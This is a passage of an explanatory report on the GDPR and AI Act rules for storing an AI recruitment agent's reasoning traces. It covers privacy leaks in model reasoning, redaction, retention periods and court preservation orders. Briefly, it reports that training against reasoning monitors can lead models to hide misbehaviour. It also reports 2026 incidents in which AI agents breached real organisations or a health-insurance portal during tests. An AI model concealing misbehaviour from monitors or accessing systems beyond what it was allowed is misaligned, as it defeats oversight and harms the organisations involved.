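Models often copy personal details into their reasoning even when their instructions forbid it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) created 20 invented user profiles with 26 fields each, such as age and health conditions. They asked models whether to share each field in eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant table, for a total of 4,160 test cases. The prompt told the models to replace the real details in their reasoning with placeholders such as "<name>".

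The eight reasoning models used real details in 19% to 78% of their traces. Seven used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. The researchers also labelled 100 traces that contained private data. About three quarters of the labels were for recollection, in which the model simply wrote down the detail it was asked about, such as the user's age.

When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without inappropriate disclosures rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces with private data also rose, by about 12 points. A vendor that checks only the agent's answers could therefore conclude that privacy had improved even though its trace log contained more personal data.

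In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) later tested whether models keep other people's records confidential, using five invented services that included a company's HR assistant and a hospital portal. Each prompt contained the records of three people, with details such as a diagnosis and a social security number, and a rule against telling the logged-in user about the other two. Protected details appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

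Most of these requests tried to extract the records, so the rates may be lower in ordinary screening. But one model, Olmo 3 7B Think, also reproduced protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data. If the recruitment agent compared several candidates in one prompt, Keller's trace could contain another applicant's details.

Both studies used synthetic records and open-weight models. They mainly counted details that the models copied from their input, so they don't show how often a recruitment agent would invent a diagnosis.

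### Who is responsible for the traces

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. These roles are separate from the AI Act's provider and deployer. The employer decides to screen applicants with the agent, so it is the controller for the screening, including the reasoning the agent generates. A vendor that hosts the agent for the employer is normally a processor. The model company is then usually a further processor, and the vendor needs the employer's authorisation to use that company.

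If the vendor copies Keller's trace into its own database for its own purposes, such as improving the agent, it becomes a controller for that copy and needs its own legal basis. The same is probably true when it keeps logs to comply with Article 19 of the AI Act, because that duty falls on the vendor. Calling the vendor a processor in the contract does not change this, so the contract should state who keeps which traces and for what purpose.

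### The legal basis

Each use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The simplest for a log is a legal obligation to keep it. As datenschutz-notizen explains, the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs helps a company show that it needs to keep them that long, although the minimum does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

The legal-obligation basis covers only what the law requires. On the narrow reading of Article 12, which best fits its text, a log can leave out the reasoning, so legal obligation is a weak basis for keeping Keller's passage. On the middle reading, this basis would cover the reasoning only in defined cases, and on the broad reading it would cover all the stored reasoning. If a court adopted the narrow reading, a company that had relied on legal obligation to keep a full archive would have no valid basis for most of it.

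The company also cannot rely on the US Justice Department's memorandum or Singapore's framework, because the GDPR requires the obligation to come from EU or member-state law.

Consent is also a poor basis, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse and can withdraw her consent at any time. The GDPR also allows processing that is necessary for steps an applicant requests before signing a contract, but the employer can assess her application without storing the reasoning afterwards.

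In most cases, the company will have to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. It must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the applicant's interests and rights do not override it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, applied these three steps to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a city council that used the agent would probably have to rely on its public task instead.

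Detecting discrimination and defending against legal claims are legitimate interests for storing the recruitment agent's traces, but "we may find the traces useful later" is too vague. The company needs the traces if it couldn't detect the risk without them, and it probably couldn't for a rare condition such as MS.

The last step is the hardest. Keller would hardly expect an employer to store the agent's speculation about her health, and a leak could harm her, but she might need that record to prove that the agent discriminated against her. The balance favours telling applicants about the storage and either keeping traces briefly under strict controls or keeping selected ones for longer. Keeping every trace for years is much harder to justify.

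### Minimising the data

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The most effective step is to remove details before they reach the model. If the vendor replaces Keller's name with an application number in every prompt, the model cannot repeat her name. The vendor can usually also remove her photograph, address and date of birth without affecting a comparison of her skills with the job description. Her past employers and dates of employment might still identify her, but the agent needs some of those.

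A vendor that runs an open-weight model can also train it to follow instructions in its reasoning. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained six small models to follow instructions about the format, style and type of reasoning, using no privacy examples. They used one set of trained adjustments while the model reasoned and another while it answered. Average scores on two privacy tests rose by about 22 and 23 percentage points, and the largest gain was 52 points.

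The improvement sometimes made the models worse at their tasks. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can lead it to hide misbehaviour. Puerto and colleagues did not do this, but a vendor that uses their method should still check whether the reasoning remains useful to investigators.

Minimisation also applies to data about staff. If the trace log records which recruiter overruled the agent and how long each recruiter spent on a CV, the employer could use it to monitor recruiters' performance. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions to people who do not need to see them. It recommends that companies limit what they use logs for and be able to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

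### Special-category data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of particularly sensitive data, such as data on health, racial or ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions, so the company needs an exception as well as a legal basis.

Article 9 probably still covers the passage even though Keller never told the employer that she had MS. The Court of Justice held in *OT* (2022) that data can fall under Article 9's prohibition if someone can deduce sensitive information from it, such as a person's sexual orientation from a spouse's name. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. Neither case was about a model's reasoning, but together they suggest that even a false diagnosis in a trace counts as health data.

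The exceptions do not easily justify storing every trace. Explicit consent has the same weaknesses as ordinary consent. The employment law exception requires a basis in EU or national law or in a collective agreement. The legal claims exception would probably cover Keller's trace once she had complained, but it is hard to extend to 1,000 applicants a day in case one of them sues. The AI Act allows providers to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The vendor could try to rely on this for a limited bias test, but would struggle to justify applying it to all stored reasoning.

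The traces that best reveal discrimination are often the ones that Article 9 makes hardest to keep. Selective storage would reduce this conflict. A health inference would be one of the triggers for storing a passage, and the selected passages would go into a restricted store. The software that checks each trace for such inferences still processes health data, so the vendor needs to identify an exception for that check too. But far fewer sensitive passages would remain in storage, and the company would have a specific reason for keeping each one.

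### Accuracy, objection and erasure

Personal data must be accurate, and people can ask a controller to correct it. If Keller does not have MS, the statement that she does is wrong, but an investigator needs to know that the model generated it. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice explained that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and that an examiner's comment could be inaccurate if it did not record the examiner's actual evaluation. By analogy, a trace is an accurate record if it reproduces the text the model generated, even if that text is false.

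The company should therefore keep the original wording, mark it as unverified model output, and attach Keller's correction. It should not copy the diagnosis into her applicant record, where a recruiter could mistake it for fact. Replacing "has MS" with "does not have MS" would destroy evidence of the mistake and create a log of reasoning that never happened.

The legal basis also affects whether Keller can have the passage deleted. If the law requires the company to keep it, she generally has no right to have it deleted. If the company relies on legitimate interests, she can object on grounds relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. If she needs the trace for her own legal claim, she can instead ask the company to keep it but restrict its use.

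A current case may clarify how far an organisation must go after an objection. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes a dispute over a register of baptisms kept by the Diocese of Ghent. A man wanted his personal details deleted, but the diocese only struck them through, so they were still legible. In a non-binding opinion of 1 October 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice, said that a person who objects may seek erasure. She added that the diocese must obscure the details if the national court finds no overriding grounds for keeping them, though it may keep the date and place of the baptism if these no longer identify him. On her view, hiding Keller's name on a recruiter's screen would not count as erasure if the database still contained it.

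The company has to find a trace before it can erase it. A search for Keller's application number would miss a passage about her in another applicant's trace. A text search can also fail if the model translated her details. Otroshi Shahreza found that most of the tested models reasoned in English and sometimes reproduced German, French or Italian records in translation. The vendor can make deletion easier by processing each application separately and storing every trace under its application number. It should also keep the text outside any hash chain that protects the log, so that it can delete the text without breaking the chain.

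### Security and impact assessment

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and a readable archive of guesses about applicants' health calls for strong protection. The company should store traces separately from its ordinary debugging logs and record who opens each one. It should also keep one applicant's stored reasoning out of another applicant's screening. Otroshi Shahreza tested what happened when a person's record was no longer in the prompt but remained in a model's earlier reasoning. In 8 of 57 such conversations, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record to the user.

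The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Such processing includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them, so the recruitment agent will very probably need an assessment. The employer, as the controller, is responsible for the assessment but needs the vendor to explain what the traces contain and where they go. The assessment should treat storing the traces as a separate activity, because the employer could run the agent without keeping its reasoning.

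Much of the work of meeting data-protection law can also support compliance with the AI Act. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that checks of the Act's record-keeping and transparency requirements often rely on GDPR tools such as impact assessments.

### What each safeguard costs an investigator

Personal details can be redacted before a trace is stored, but software misses many of them. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder et al., 2026) tested five detectors on the output of six models. A set of pattern rules found an average of 41% of the personal details. The best detector, a version of Claude Opus acting as a judge, averaged 85% but performed badly on the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers prompted the models to write out their steps, so the figures may differ for traces that reasoning models generate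 on their own.

Redaction can also remove the evidence an investigator needs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using records of synthetic data workflows serving several customers. In some runs they introduced a fault, such as retrieving customer B's records when the request was for customer A's. A diagnostic program read a redacted record of the run and proposed a repair. Other software then applied the repair and checked the result.

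The original records led to the correct output in all 210 faulty runs, but the records with pattern-based redaction did so in only 140. After redaction, the program could no longer detect that the request and the retrieved records belonged to different customers, so it missed all 60 faults of this kind. The redaction also protected customers poorly. Across all 240 runs, 210 faulty and 30 without faults, a matching program could still single out the requested customer in 225, often because an encoded identifier remained elsewhere in the record.

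Pseudonyms worked better. When Xu and colleagues replaced each customer's identifiers with a code that stayed the same within a run, the program again succeeded in all 210 faulty runs, and the matching program identified nobody. However, the researchers had designed the codes for the kinds of identifier the matching program looked for. An attacker who instead knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 runs, whichever of the 15 methods they used to prepare the records. In the recruitment example, an unusual number of patents or an exact employment date could also identify Keller.

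A third method stored only the result of a comparison, such as that none of the records belonged to the requested customer. The original diagnostic program did as well with this method, but an independently written one succeeded in 39 of 42 faulty runs, compared with all 42 when it used pseudonyms. The vendor could similarly record that a trace contained a health inference with no support in the CV. An investigator would then have to trust the software that made the comparison.

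How much redaction hinders an investigation depends on what the investigator wants to know. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) replaced names, emails and similar details in conversations between agents, then used its own tracing method to work out which agent had written which text. The redaction barely affected the results, apart from a small drop in two of the larger arrangements. A vendor may not need Keller's name to find out which step failed, but it needs the inference about MS to find out why she scored 62.

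| Safeguard | What remains of Keller's passage | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | "[NAME] … volunteers for a [HEALTH] charity. She has [HEALTH] …" | The investigator cannot tell which condition the model inferred or whether the CV supported it |
| Pseudonymisation | The same passage, with "Applicant 4821" instead of her name | The investigator needs a separate key to connect the trace with her complaint |
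| A stored finding instead of the text | "Unsupported health inference; score lowered by 10" | The investigator cannot check the finding against the original wording |
| Encryption with split keys | The full passage, in unreadable form | The key holders have to cooperate, and the text is lost if too many parts of the key disappear |
| Restricted access | The full passage | Fewer people can notice a problem that nobody is looking for |

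Splitting the decryption key prevents any single person from opening the traces. The vendor could divide the key between itself, the employer and an independent trustee so that any two parts are enough to decrypt them. Neither the vendor nor the employer could then block an investigation by withholding its part. If each application has its own key, the company can also make a trace permanently unreadable, even in backup copies, by destroying that key.

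For the recruitment agent, the best combination would be to remove names before the model call, encrypt the stored text with split keys, and keep automated findings in the ordinary log. Staff could then monitor the agent without reading about applicants' health, and an investigator could still recover Keller's passage. Redacting the passage at capture would give her more privacy but could remove the only evidence of why she lost 10 points.

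### Whether pseudonyms or hashes escape the GDPR

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of a failed bank for comments. It sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a code instead of each author's name, and only the agency could match the codes to people. Under the ruling, such data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. But the agency could identify them, so it still had to tell them in advance that Deloitte would receive their comments.

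The case concerned the data-protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation take a similar approach. The same data may be personal for the controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient that cannot identify anyone from it.

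The ruling therefore gives the vendor only limited help. If the vendor removed all identifying details from traces and gave them to an outside researcher, they might not be personal data for the researcher. They would still be personal data for the employer, which can look up applicant 4821, and for a vendor acting as the employer's processor. Similarly, the vendor cannot read an encrypted trace from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it stores the trace next to Keller's application number, so it should treat the whole entry as data about her.

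A company can't avoid the GDPR altogether by storing only hashes if an investigator needs to be able to use the log. An entry with Keller's application number, a score of 62 and a hash is personal data because of the application number and the score, whether or not the hash itself is personal data. The GDPR also applied earlier, when the agent generated the passage and the software read it to calculate the hash.

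A hash can reveal the original text if that text is short. If the vendor hashed the entry "inferred condition: MS", anyone with the hash could try the same phrase with each of a few thousand disease names and find the match. Including a secret key in the calculation would prevent outsiders from doing this, but not the vendor. Nobody could realistically guess the exact text of a 2,000-token trace, but anyone with a copy could confirm that it matched the hash.

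If the vendor deletes the text, the application number and every other link to Keller, the hash of a long trace may stop being personal data, but an investigator could then no longer connect it with her case. The argument that a hash is not personal data is stronger for outsiders. A timestamping service that receives only the log's latest hash has no realistic way to identify an applicant, so under the court's approach the hash is probably not personal data for that service.

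### The proposed GDPR amendments

The EU is considering changes to several of these rules but had not adopted them by late November 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a negotiating position. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position.

The Council's text would keep the current definition of personal data. Lewis Silkin explains that a new Article 25a would clarify when pseudonymised data counts as personal data, in line with *EDPS v SRB*. Organisations would no longer have to report a data breach unless it is likely to pose a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to report it instead of 72.

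The proposals on AI could affect trace logs more. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the Council added safeguards to a proposed exception for using sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems. Depending on its final wording, that exception might cover health inferences in an agent's reasoning.

Another provision, Article 88bis, deals with legitimate interests. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb argues that the provision would presume that companies training or using AI have an overriding legitimate interest. If so, a vendor could more easily justify processing applicants' data with the agent, and perhaps storing the traces. The text would still refer to the right to object. noyb also claims that the Council's changes would narrow the definition of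 personal data. The definition itself would stay the same, so noyb is predicting how the new rule on pseudonyms would affect it in practice.

A vendor that designs its log around these proposals may have to change the log if Parliament rejects them. Until the EU adopts new rules, the vendor and the employer have to justify under the current GDPR why they are keeping Keller's trace.

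## Setting how long traces are kept

Once a company has a valid reason to store Keller's trace, it must decide when to delete it. The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs. The GDPR sets a maximum that depends on the company's purpose, with no fixed number. A lawsuit can override the date the company chooses.

### The periods in the AI Act

Articles 19(1) and 26(6) set the same minimum retention period for the vendor's and the employer's logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may therefore be too short. If rejected applicants often complained after eight months, the employer would struggle to argue that six months was appropriate for a recruitment system.

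The exception for data-protection law could shorten the period. The amended Article 2(7), as published on EUR-Lex, adds that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two articles on specific uses of data. But the GDPR sets no period for logs, so a vendor that deleted its whole Article 12 log after a month would be relying on a general principle to override the explicit period in the AI Act. On the narrow reading, which puts reasoning text outside that log, the vendor could more easily defend deleting the text after a month.

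Documentation must be kept much longer. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. These documents mostly describe the agent in general, but Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation contains, includes test logs. The vendor may therefore have to keep reasoning recorded in its tests for ten years, even though it can delete reasoning about a real applicant after six months.

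Article 18 also requires member states to determine how the documentation remains available if the provider goes bankrupt. Article 19 has no such rule for logs, so a small vendor's traces may be lost if the vendor fails.

Financial institutions keep both the logs and the technical documentation with the records that EU financial services law requires. Much of that law concerns services to clients, so a bank may find that it sets no retention period for the logs of an AI recruitment agent. It would be safest to treat six months as the minimum. Mahale adds that financial record-keeping rules are not designed to capture the detail needed to identify which of an agent's steps caused a decision.

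All these periods begin to matter for the recruitment agent on 2 December 2027, when the postponed duties start to apply.

### What the model company keeps

The vendor's schedule covers only its own copies. If the vendor uses a hosted model, the model company deletes the readable raw trace on its own timetable. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally deleted API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, but could keep content longer if they had flagged it as a possible breach of their usage rules. The companies can change these periods, so the vendor should check its contract for the current one and ask whether it applies to reasoning as well as answers.

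Zero data retention cuts the time the supplier keeps traces to almost nothing. This protects applicants, because the supplier then has no copy to leak or be ordered to hand over. But it leaves the vendor's log as the only one. If that log contains only an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning, the copy is useful only while the supplier has a working key. A vendor that plans to keep encrypted traces for six months should ask its supplier to confirm in writing that it will still be able to decrypt them then, even if the supplier has retired the model. US prosecutors may ask whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable.

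An article on Mondaq argues that a company should be able to defend a decision not to keep AI records. It advises companies to secure contractual rights to access, export, preserve and delete them during a dispute and after the contract ends.

### How long a purpose lasts

Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The company therefore has to work out how long it might need each record. When it collects applicants' data, it must also tell them the retention period, or at least the criteria for setting it.

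Deadlines for complaints under national law help determine how long to keep traces. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination from the employer, and then three months from that claim to sue. If the company kept every trace for three months, it would still have the relevant one when the claim arrived and could keep it for any lawsuit.

In France, an applicant has five years to bring a discrimination claim, counted from when the discrimination came to light. An employer would struggle to use that rule to justify keeping every guess about every applicant's health for five years, but it might keep a short record of each decision for longer than a German employer would.

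Guidance on ordinary logs gives a rough benchmark. In 2021 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, recommended that organisations keep logs of user activity for six months to a year, and accepted longer periods in justified cases. Those logs mainly serve security, for instance by showing which recruiter opened a file. A reasoning trace contains much more about the applicant, which is a reason to prefer the lower end of that range.

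### How late incidents come to light

A company may also need traces to investigate a failure that nobody noticed at the time. Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long that can take:

- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached real organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April.
- A test of Google's Gemini led to an intrusion in May, and confirmation came only in September.
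- An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the access came to light in August.

| Incident | Delay | Traces under a 30-day rule | Traces under a six-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Three to four months for the earliest breaches | Lost for the earliest breaches | Kept |
| Gemini test | Three to five months | Lost | Kept, with at least a month to spare |
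| Medicare portal | Six to eleven weeks | Lost | Kept |

A 90-day rule would have saved the traces from the Medicare portal, but not those from the Gemini test or Anthropic's earliest breaches.

The delays may overstate the problem, because a company can discover an incident and save the traces well before the public hears of it. OpenAI, for example, linked July's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents within about ten days. Model companies may also keep logs of their own tests longer than they keep customers' data.

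The three cases are good evidence that 30 days is too short. However, a sample from a single year cannot include incidents that take years to discover, so it does not establish that six months is long enough.

A company's systems may also keep traces for a different period than its written policy states. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes clients who take three days to report that they cannot find their logs, or that they never stored logs they thought they had. Her cases concern shadow AI, which is AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often gone before investigators arrive. The recruitment vendor could check its own log by trying to retrieve the traces for an application from five months ago.

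### The OpenAI preservation order

A court can also stop a company from deleting data on schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, alleging that they used its articles without permission to build their AI systems. Other news organisations joined later (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In May 2024 the plaintiffs asked OpenAI for chat logs related to their content, including users' queries paired with the responses.

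In January 2025, OpenAI opposed a request for a preservation order, arguing that it was disproportionate and contrary to the company's retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the order on 13 May. The law firm Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) quotes the order's central instruction, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The instruction applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang refused days later to reconsider the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overrule her.

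OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. For other API customers, the normal 30-day deletion period no longer applied. A vendor that had promised job applicants that its supplier would delete their data after 30 days could not have kept that promise.

The duty to keep saving new logs ended in the autumn. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), another law firm's account, dates the change to October. On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement that ended the duty for most users as of 26 September but required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved.

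By then the plaintiffs were also seeking the logs themselves. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses conversation logs before moving them to long-term storage, and can then search little beyond metadata such as the date. To find every conversation that mentioned The New York Times, it would first have to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The plaintiffs proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

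They then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to search it and produce only the relevant conversations. It cited the plaintiffs' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations might be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang declined to reconsider in December. She found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that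 in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles.

The plaintiffs asked for sanctions on 9 July. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* quotes their claim that OpenAI had also compressed tens of billions of logs on 24 occasions since the original complaint, making them unsearchable and "functionally unavailable".

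OpenAI called the allegations false and has said its limits on sharing logs protect users' privacy. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that on 14 August OpenAI urged the judge to reject the sanctions and denied violating the preservation order.

The recruitment vendor can avoid a similar dispute over compression by keeping an index of application numbers and dates outside any compressed archive. It could then find one applicant's traces without unpacking everyone else's.

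The instruction Katten quotes does not mention reasoning traces. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, which somewhat supports the view that "all output log data" included them. But the plaintiffs had asked for responses to users' queries, and OpenAI's filing describes the sample as conversations, without mentioning reasoning.

The sample could contain few traces in any case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), it runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business and API customers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so only the last three of those 24 months could include any. The dispute therefore gives little indication whether a court would order a company to produce reasoning text.

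A future plaintiff could specifically request reasoning traces. Katten explains that US courts generally treat AI prompts, outputs and logs like other electronic evidence, including data on another company's servers if a party to the lawsuit can access it. An American employer that expected a rejected applicant to sue would be unwise to let its software delete the traces from that person's application.

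It would not necessarily have to keep everyone else's. One decision in the OpenAI litigation found that certain chat logs were irrelevant, so the rule on lost electronic evidence did not apply to their accidental loss. The article on Mondaq advises companies to check that they can preserve relevant AI records without keeping every interaction.

A US order does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a European company would have to rely on another legal basis, such as legitimate interests.

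### Whether to keep traces for ten years

Requirement R10 in Mahale's specification would make providers keep the records of individual runs for ten years, as the Act already requires for documentation. Mahale points out that the Act's minimum for logs is only six months, so a provider may have deleted the record of a decision before an authority asks about it. This is a serious concern when harm builds up slowly. A small bias against applicants with career gaps might take years of hiring data to detect, and by then a six-month log would cover only the most recent applicants it affected.

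The two periods also start at different times. The documentation period runs from the date the system went on the market, while a log's age naturally runs from the day the system created it. Suppose the vendor first sells the agent in January 2028 and gives all traces the same end date as the documentation. The vendor would keep a trace from that month for ten years, but one from December 2037 for only about a month, less than the Act's minimum. Keeping every trace for ten years from its creation would meet the minimum, but the vendor would then hold the December 2037 trace until December 2047.

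Mahale acknowledges that R10 raises a question about storage limitation but does not analyse it. Ten years is probably too long to keep reasoning text under that principle. The technical documentation mostly describes software, whereas ten years of traces would cover 3.65 million applications, most of them from people who never complained. A ten-year archive also fits poorly with the AI Act's exception for using sensitive data to correct bias. Under the new Article 4a, in the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, providers must delete such data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

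The vendor could serve part of Mahale's purpose without using applicants' data. It could invent 300 applications, run them through every new version of the agent, and keep the complete records for ten years, including the reasoning and token probabilities. These records would take up about 1 GB per version. An investigator in 2035 could then see how the 2028 version treated a career gap. But the test records could not show what determined Keller's score, so the vendor still needs to keep real traces for longer when it has a specific reason to.

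### A schedule for the recruitment agent

The schedule below assumes that the vendor can read its model's reasoning and that a trigger, such as an inference about health, occurs in 5% of applications.

| Record | How long to keep it | Amount held at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities for real applicants | Do not store them | None |
| Reasoning text for every application | Six months | 182,500 applications, about 15 GB |
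| Reasoning text after a trigger | Up to one year, with a review after six months | Up to 18,250 applications, about 1.5 GB |
| Event log without reasoning text | One year | 365,000 applications |
| Everything relevant to a complaint, incident or lawsuit | Until the matter and any appeal are over | Depends on the number of cases |
| Technical documentation and records of the invented applications | Until at least ten years after the agent goes on the market | About 1 GB for each version's test records |

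Keeping all the reasoning text for six months would meet the Act's minimum even if a court adopted the broad reading, and it would have covered the three incidents of 2026. A vendor confident in the narrow reading could choose three months instead. That would halve the number of applicants in the main archive and still leave time for a German applicant's first letter, but the vendor could lose the traces of a failure that took as long to emerge as the Gemini intrusion.

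Suppose the agent rejects Keller on 1 March 2028. If the vendor's software flags the guess about her MS, the passage can stay in the restricted store until 1 March 2029. If the software misses it, the text stays with everyone else's until 1 September 2028. A complaint in June would stop the deletion in either case. If she complained in October and the software had missed the passage, the company would have only the event log and a hash. Someone at the company must have the authority to stop a single application's records from being deleted, and the instruction must also cover the backups.

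A vendor that uses a hosted model can apply the same periods to the summaries and encrypted copies it stores. If its supplier deletes readable text after 30 days, the vendor would have to request a raw trace within that time or rely on the supplier to decrypt the stored copy later. Under zero data retention, the vendor would have to rely on the supplier to decrypt its copy.

Storage costs hardly affect these choices. Reasoning text takes up about 15 GB over six months and 292 GB over ten years. Token probabilities take up about 0.6 TB and 11.7 TB over the same periods. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the full ten-year archives would cost about $6 a month for the text and $234 a month for the probabilities.

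The risk of exposure matters more than the cost of storage. Keeping traces longer increases the amount of text that an attacker could steal, a court could demand, and the company would have to search whenever an applicant asks for erasure. Extending the period for reasoning text from six months to ten years would eventually add less than $6 a month to the vendor's storage bill, but a single leak could then expose the agent's guesses about people in another 3.5 million applications.

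## Giving authorities and affected people access to traces

As long as a company stores a trace, someone outside the company may ask to see it. An authority may want to check whether the recruitment agent discriminates, and Maria Keller may want to know why she scored 62. The law gives the authority and Keller different rights, and none of the provisions that grant these rights mentions reasoning traces. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply to the agent.

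| Who asks | Legal basis | Whom they ask | What they can get | Does it cover a stored trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent authority | AI Act, Article 21(2) | The vendor | Logs under Article 12 | Only if the trace is part of the log |
| Market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 74, and Regulation 2019/1020 | The vendor or the employer | Documentation, data sets, sometimes source code, and other information on compliance | Probably, if it is relevant to compliance |
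| Fundamental-rights body | AI Act, Article 77 | The company or the market surveillance authority | Documentation that exists because of the Act | Arguably |
| Data-protection authority | GDPR, Article 58 | The employer or the vendor | Any personal data and information it needs | Yes |
| European Commission | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The model company | Documentation, information and access to the model | If the Commission needs it to assess the model company |
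| Keller | AI Act, Article 86 | The employer | An explanation of the decision | No |
| Keller | GDPR, Article 15 | The employer | A copy of her data, and sometimes an explanation of the logic | Yes, where it concerns her |

### Logs and their level of detail

Under Article 21(1), an authority can ask a provider for all the information and documentation needed to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 21(2) lets the authority request the system's automatically generated logs as well. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, the authority must give reasons for its request, and the provider need only give access to logs under its control. If OpenAI has the only readable copy of a trace, the provider can therefore comply by handing over the summary or encrypted copy it has logged.

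Mahale finds this right weak because the Act doesn't specify what recruitment systems must log, so the provider decides how detailed a record the authority can access. Suppose two vendors sell similar agents. One logs all ten traces for each application, while the other logs only the times, inputs and scores. Both can fully answer the same request, but only the first vendor's log can reveal that its agent guessed at an applicant's illness. Keeping the better log also exposes that vendor to more criticism, which gives companies a reason to log less.

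The provider's choice is limited because the log must still serve the three uses in Article 12(2). An authority that finds the log inadequate can conclude that the agent breaches Article 12 and demand a better log. But the improved log would cover only future applicants, because nobody can recover reasoning that the vendor never stored.

### Documentation, data and source code

The European Commission's *Article 74* also requires providers to give market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authorities need this for their work. Authorities can access source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have exhausted the checks they can make with the documentation and data, or found them insufficient.

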